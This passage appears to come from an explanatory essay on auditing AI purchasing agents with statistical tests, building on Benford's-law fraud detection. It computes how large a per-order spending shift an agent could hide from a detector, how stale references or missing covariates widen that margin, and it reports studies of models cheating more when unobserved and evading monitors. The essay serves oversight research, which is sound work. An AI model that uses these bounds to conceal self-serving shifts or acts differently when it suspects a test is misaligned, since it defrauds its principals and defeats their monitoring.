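| Test | 200 values | 500 values | 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| First two digits | 2.2% | 4.2% | 12.8% |
| Largest gap | 12.1% | 36.0% | 71.1% |
| Equal sums | 22.2% | 59.8% | 92.1% |
| Combination | 19.1% | 55.9% | 89.7% |

The new tests are better, but they still need a lot of data. Evenly spread remainders create a true gap of only about 0.047, which chance variation can easily hide when there are only a few hundred values.

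The tests' power also depends on which distribution the false digits come from. Barabesi and colleagues tried remainders from lognormal distributions, which are skewed and common in economic data. With 500 values, the largest-gap test detected 99.7% of manipulated samples at the narrowest spread they tried and 10.5% at the widest. A widely spread lognormal distribution nearly follows Benford's law, so its later digits are close to genuine ones.

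In genuine Benford data, the first digit and the remainder are slightly correlated, at 0.056. Combining digits from unrelated numbers removes this correlation, even if the remainders follow Benford's law perfectly. But detecting that the correlation is missing, with 80% power at the 1% significance level, would take about 3,700 values.

Rounding can cause false alarms. When honest values were rounded to two significant digits, the largest-gap test flagged all the simulated samples of 500 values, and the equal-sums test flagged 76%. With three digits, the rates were 2.0% and 1.6%, close to the intended 1%. Barabesi and colleagues correct for this by rounding their simulated honest data the same way as the trader's data. An auditor would need the same correction for an agent that sets budgets in round numbers such as $450.

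They also applied the tests to two real traders whom investigators considered suspicious. One trader's 290 distinct values had a p-value of about 0.6 on the first-digit test and below 0.0001 on the equal-sums test. The other trader's 2,298 values had p-values of 0.58 on the first-digit test and 0.004 on the combination. The second trader's close fit to the first-digit law is itself odd, because that trader dealt in about one type of good for every 20 transactions, and earlier research suggests the law needs at least one for every five.

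Barabesi and colleagues do not claim that either trader committed fraud, since lawful trading could also affect the digits. About four in 1,000 honest traders would get a p-value of 0.004 or less, so the strength of that evidence depends on how many traders the investigators screened. Digit tests also can't show whether a trader's values are too low overall. Other methods compare each declared value with the market for the same goods.

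### The cost of hiding

An optimizer gives up little by imitating a statistic that has little to do with its gain, such as the frequency of first digits. It gives up more when its gain comes from shifting the quantity that the auditor tests. For example, if duty is a fixed percentage of declared value, an importer whose declared values had exactly the same distribution as honest declarations of the same goods would save no duty on average.

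Suppose a purchasing agent's score rises with every dollar it spends, and it raises each order by μ on average. Without this shift, the amounts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. A detector's advantage is its power minus its false-positive rate, which is zero for a detector that flags logs at random. A limit on the advantage follows in four steps:

- No detector's advantage can exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions of the whole log, with and without the shift. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.
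- Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(K/2), where K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats.
- For one order, the divergence is μ²/(2σ²). For n independent orders, it adds up to nμ²/(2σ²).
- The advantage is therefore at most μ√n/(2σ), which is no more than 0.1 if μ ≤ 0.2σ/√n.

As the log grows, an agent can therefore hide a smaller shift in each order, and the total hidden gain, nμ, grows only with the square root of n. That total is 2σ over 100 orders and 20σ over 10,000. With σ = $60, the agent can hide $1.20 per order in the shorter log, or $120 in total, and 12 cents per order in the longer one, or $1,200 in total.

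By comparison, an agent that raised each of 10,000 orders by $6 would gain $60,000. The average order would be ten standard errors too high, so almost any reasonable test would flag the log. To keep any test's advantage below 0.1, this agent would have to give up 98% of the gain.

The limit is quite tight. At the largest shift it allows, the best test with a 5% false-positive rate has a power of about 7%. A larger shift may also go unnoticed. Reaching 80% power on 10,000 orders takes a shift of about $1.49 per order, or $14,900 in total, so an agent that accepts some risk of detection can gain considerably more than $1,200.

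### When the auditor doesn't know the reference

This calculation assumes that the auditor knows the reference distribution exactly. If the auditor estimates its average from m orders in comparison runs, the difference between that estimate and the log's average has a standard error of σ√(1/n + 1/m). Once n is much larger than m, a longer log hardly reduces this error. The agent can then hide roughly the same shift in every additional order, so the total gain grows in proportion to n.

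The table gives the total gain at which a comparison of averages still has an advantage of at most 0.1.

| Orders in the log | Reference known exactly | Reference estimated from 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $120 | $126 |
| 10,000 | $1,200 | $3,980 |
| 1,000,000 | $12,000 | $380,000 |

More comparison orders solve that problem, but they don't help if the reference is out of date. If vendors may have raised prices by $3 since the comparison runs, the auditor can't distinguish a $3 shift from a price rise. Over 10,000 orders, a shift of that size could hide $30,000, or 25 times the original limit. Some selective reporting is undetectable for a similar reason, because nobody knows the distribution of true effects. Randomly moving the limit for some current runs helps, since runs with and without the change then face the same prices.

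### Testing several quantities together

An auditor can reduce the hidden gain by using other quantities that are correlated with the one the agent shifts. Suppose the amount the agent spends on each order has a correlation of 0.9 with the list price of the item the department requested. Among orders with the same list price, the standard deviation of the amount is only σ√(1 − 0.9²), or about $26 instead of $60. The agent can't change the list prices, so the total it can hide in 10,000 orders falls from $1,200 to about $520.

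If the agent has to shift several independent quantities to make its gain, the evidence from each adds up. For example, if it shifts four quantities by the same number of standard deviations, the largest shift it can hide in each is half what it could hide if it shifted only one.

Matching one statistic can also disturb another. The traders in the manipulated-Benford model match the expected distribution of first digits but break the relationship between the first digit and the remaining digits. Combining tests normally reduces power somewhat, but the reduction can be small. In the simulations with 500 values, the combined test detected 55.9% of the manipulated samples, compared with 59.8% for the better of its two parts.

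Joint tests still cover only what the auditor records. If an agent steered orders to a favored vendor without changing any amounts, tests of the amounts would not detect this. The auditor would also need to test the choice of vendor.

### How well language models produce random numbers

An agent that adjusts real purchases doesn't have to generate noise, because the prices and requests already contain it, but an agent that invents entries such as time estimates or measurements does. Recent studies show that language models are bad at generating natural noise without help.

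In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions. A set of numbers passed if a standard test could not reject it at the 1% level. When a model produced all the numbers in one response, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models passed on none.

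The numbers that models generate can vary far too little. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write descriptions of people whose heights should have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The actual standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm. Even at 5.6 cm, a variance test on 30 normally distributed heights would almost always detect the difference from 10 cm.

Models fail to choose randomly even when the instructions explain why randomness matters. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not predict the choice. An attacker would succeed 75% of the time against a perfectly random inspector, but one who had learned a model's pattern of choices could succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, because each model had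 one server it almost never inspected.

Changing the sampling settings did not solve the problem. Asking for many numbers at once sometimes produced about the right proportions, but Gu and colleagues found sequences that repeated every ten values. Such a sequence would pass a test of its proportions but fail a test of its order.

Newer studies still find this weakness, though not in every task. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that no tested model could reliably follow prescribed probabilities without a randomization tool. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models chose four-digit PINs almost uniformly, but their coin flips were much worse and depended on the language of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered tails in English but leaned toward heads in French.

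Noise that an agent invents can add a fingerprint. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes several methods that identify a model from the numbers or symbols it chooses. An auditor might use such a method to check whether values reported as measurements came from the agent's model.

This weakness largely disappears when the randomness comes from outside the model, so auditors shouldn't rely on it. Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to convert it into a draw from another distribution. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters passed the tests for both uniform and normal distributions. An agent that can run code may therefore be able to produce convincing noise, although a complete log would show the code. But some Gemini models kept getting the same values from their code, probably because the system restarted the random number generator from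 the same point each time.

### How well current systems conceal misbehavior

The sampling studies measure only a skill that concealment might need. Evidence on concealment itself comes mainly from real incidents. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by METR in October 2026, Rein (2026) judged that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers. Recent incidents left a lot of evidence in the systems' reasoning, logs and other records. In one case at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing its behavior three minutes later.

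This is somewhat reassuring, but investigators know only about incidents that left enough evidence for someone to notice, so a system that concealed its misbehavior well would be missing from the sample. The judgment also concerns conspicuous acts such as hacking other companies, which are much harder to hide than a 12-cent shift in the average order.

Misbehavior may also be getting harder to catch. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening.

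### Unannounced tests, independent records and reserved detectors

An agent that recognizes a test may behave differently during it, which would spoil the comparison runs. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed two Claude models in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

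The author calls these results, which come from a single artificial environment, very tentative. If they hold in other environments, announced tests could understate a model's misbehavior by a factor of about five. An auditor should therefore tell the agent which spending limit applies but not that anyone is studying its response. The auditor can also choose the statistics in advance without disclosing them.

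Independent records help because an agent that matches the expected noise in its own log may not be able to match a vendor's invoices too. When peralice examined some of Fable 5.2's apparently honest solutions, the numbers the model had described differed slightly from those in its code, which a reviewer who read only the description would have missed. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, similarly reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue.

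Rein recommends treating everything an AI system produces, including its transcripts and reasoning, as untrusted. The systems that record and display this material therefore need the same protection as other security-critical systems. At a minimum, the purchasing agent should have no way to edit the invoices or the auditor's copy of the log.

A detector kept out of training remains useful for measurement. In the example with 1,000 versions of an agent, suppose the firm had reserved a second detector that flags each of the two kinds of offending version 60% of the time. After three rounds of discarding the versions that the original detector flagged, the reserved detector would still have a power of 60%, so the firm could use it to estimate that about nine offending versions remained.

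This works only if the two detectors rely on different evidence. If both look for a cluster just below $500, selection against one will weaken the other. If the firm keeps adjusting the training until the reserved detector's alarms stop, it is selecting against that detector too, even if the detector's output never enters the reward.
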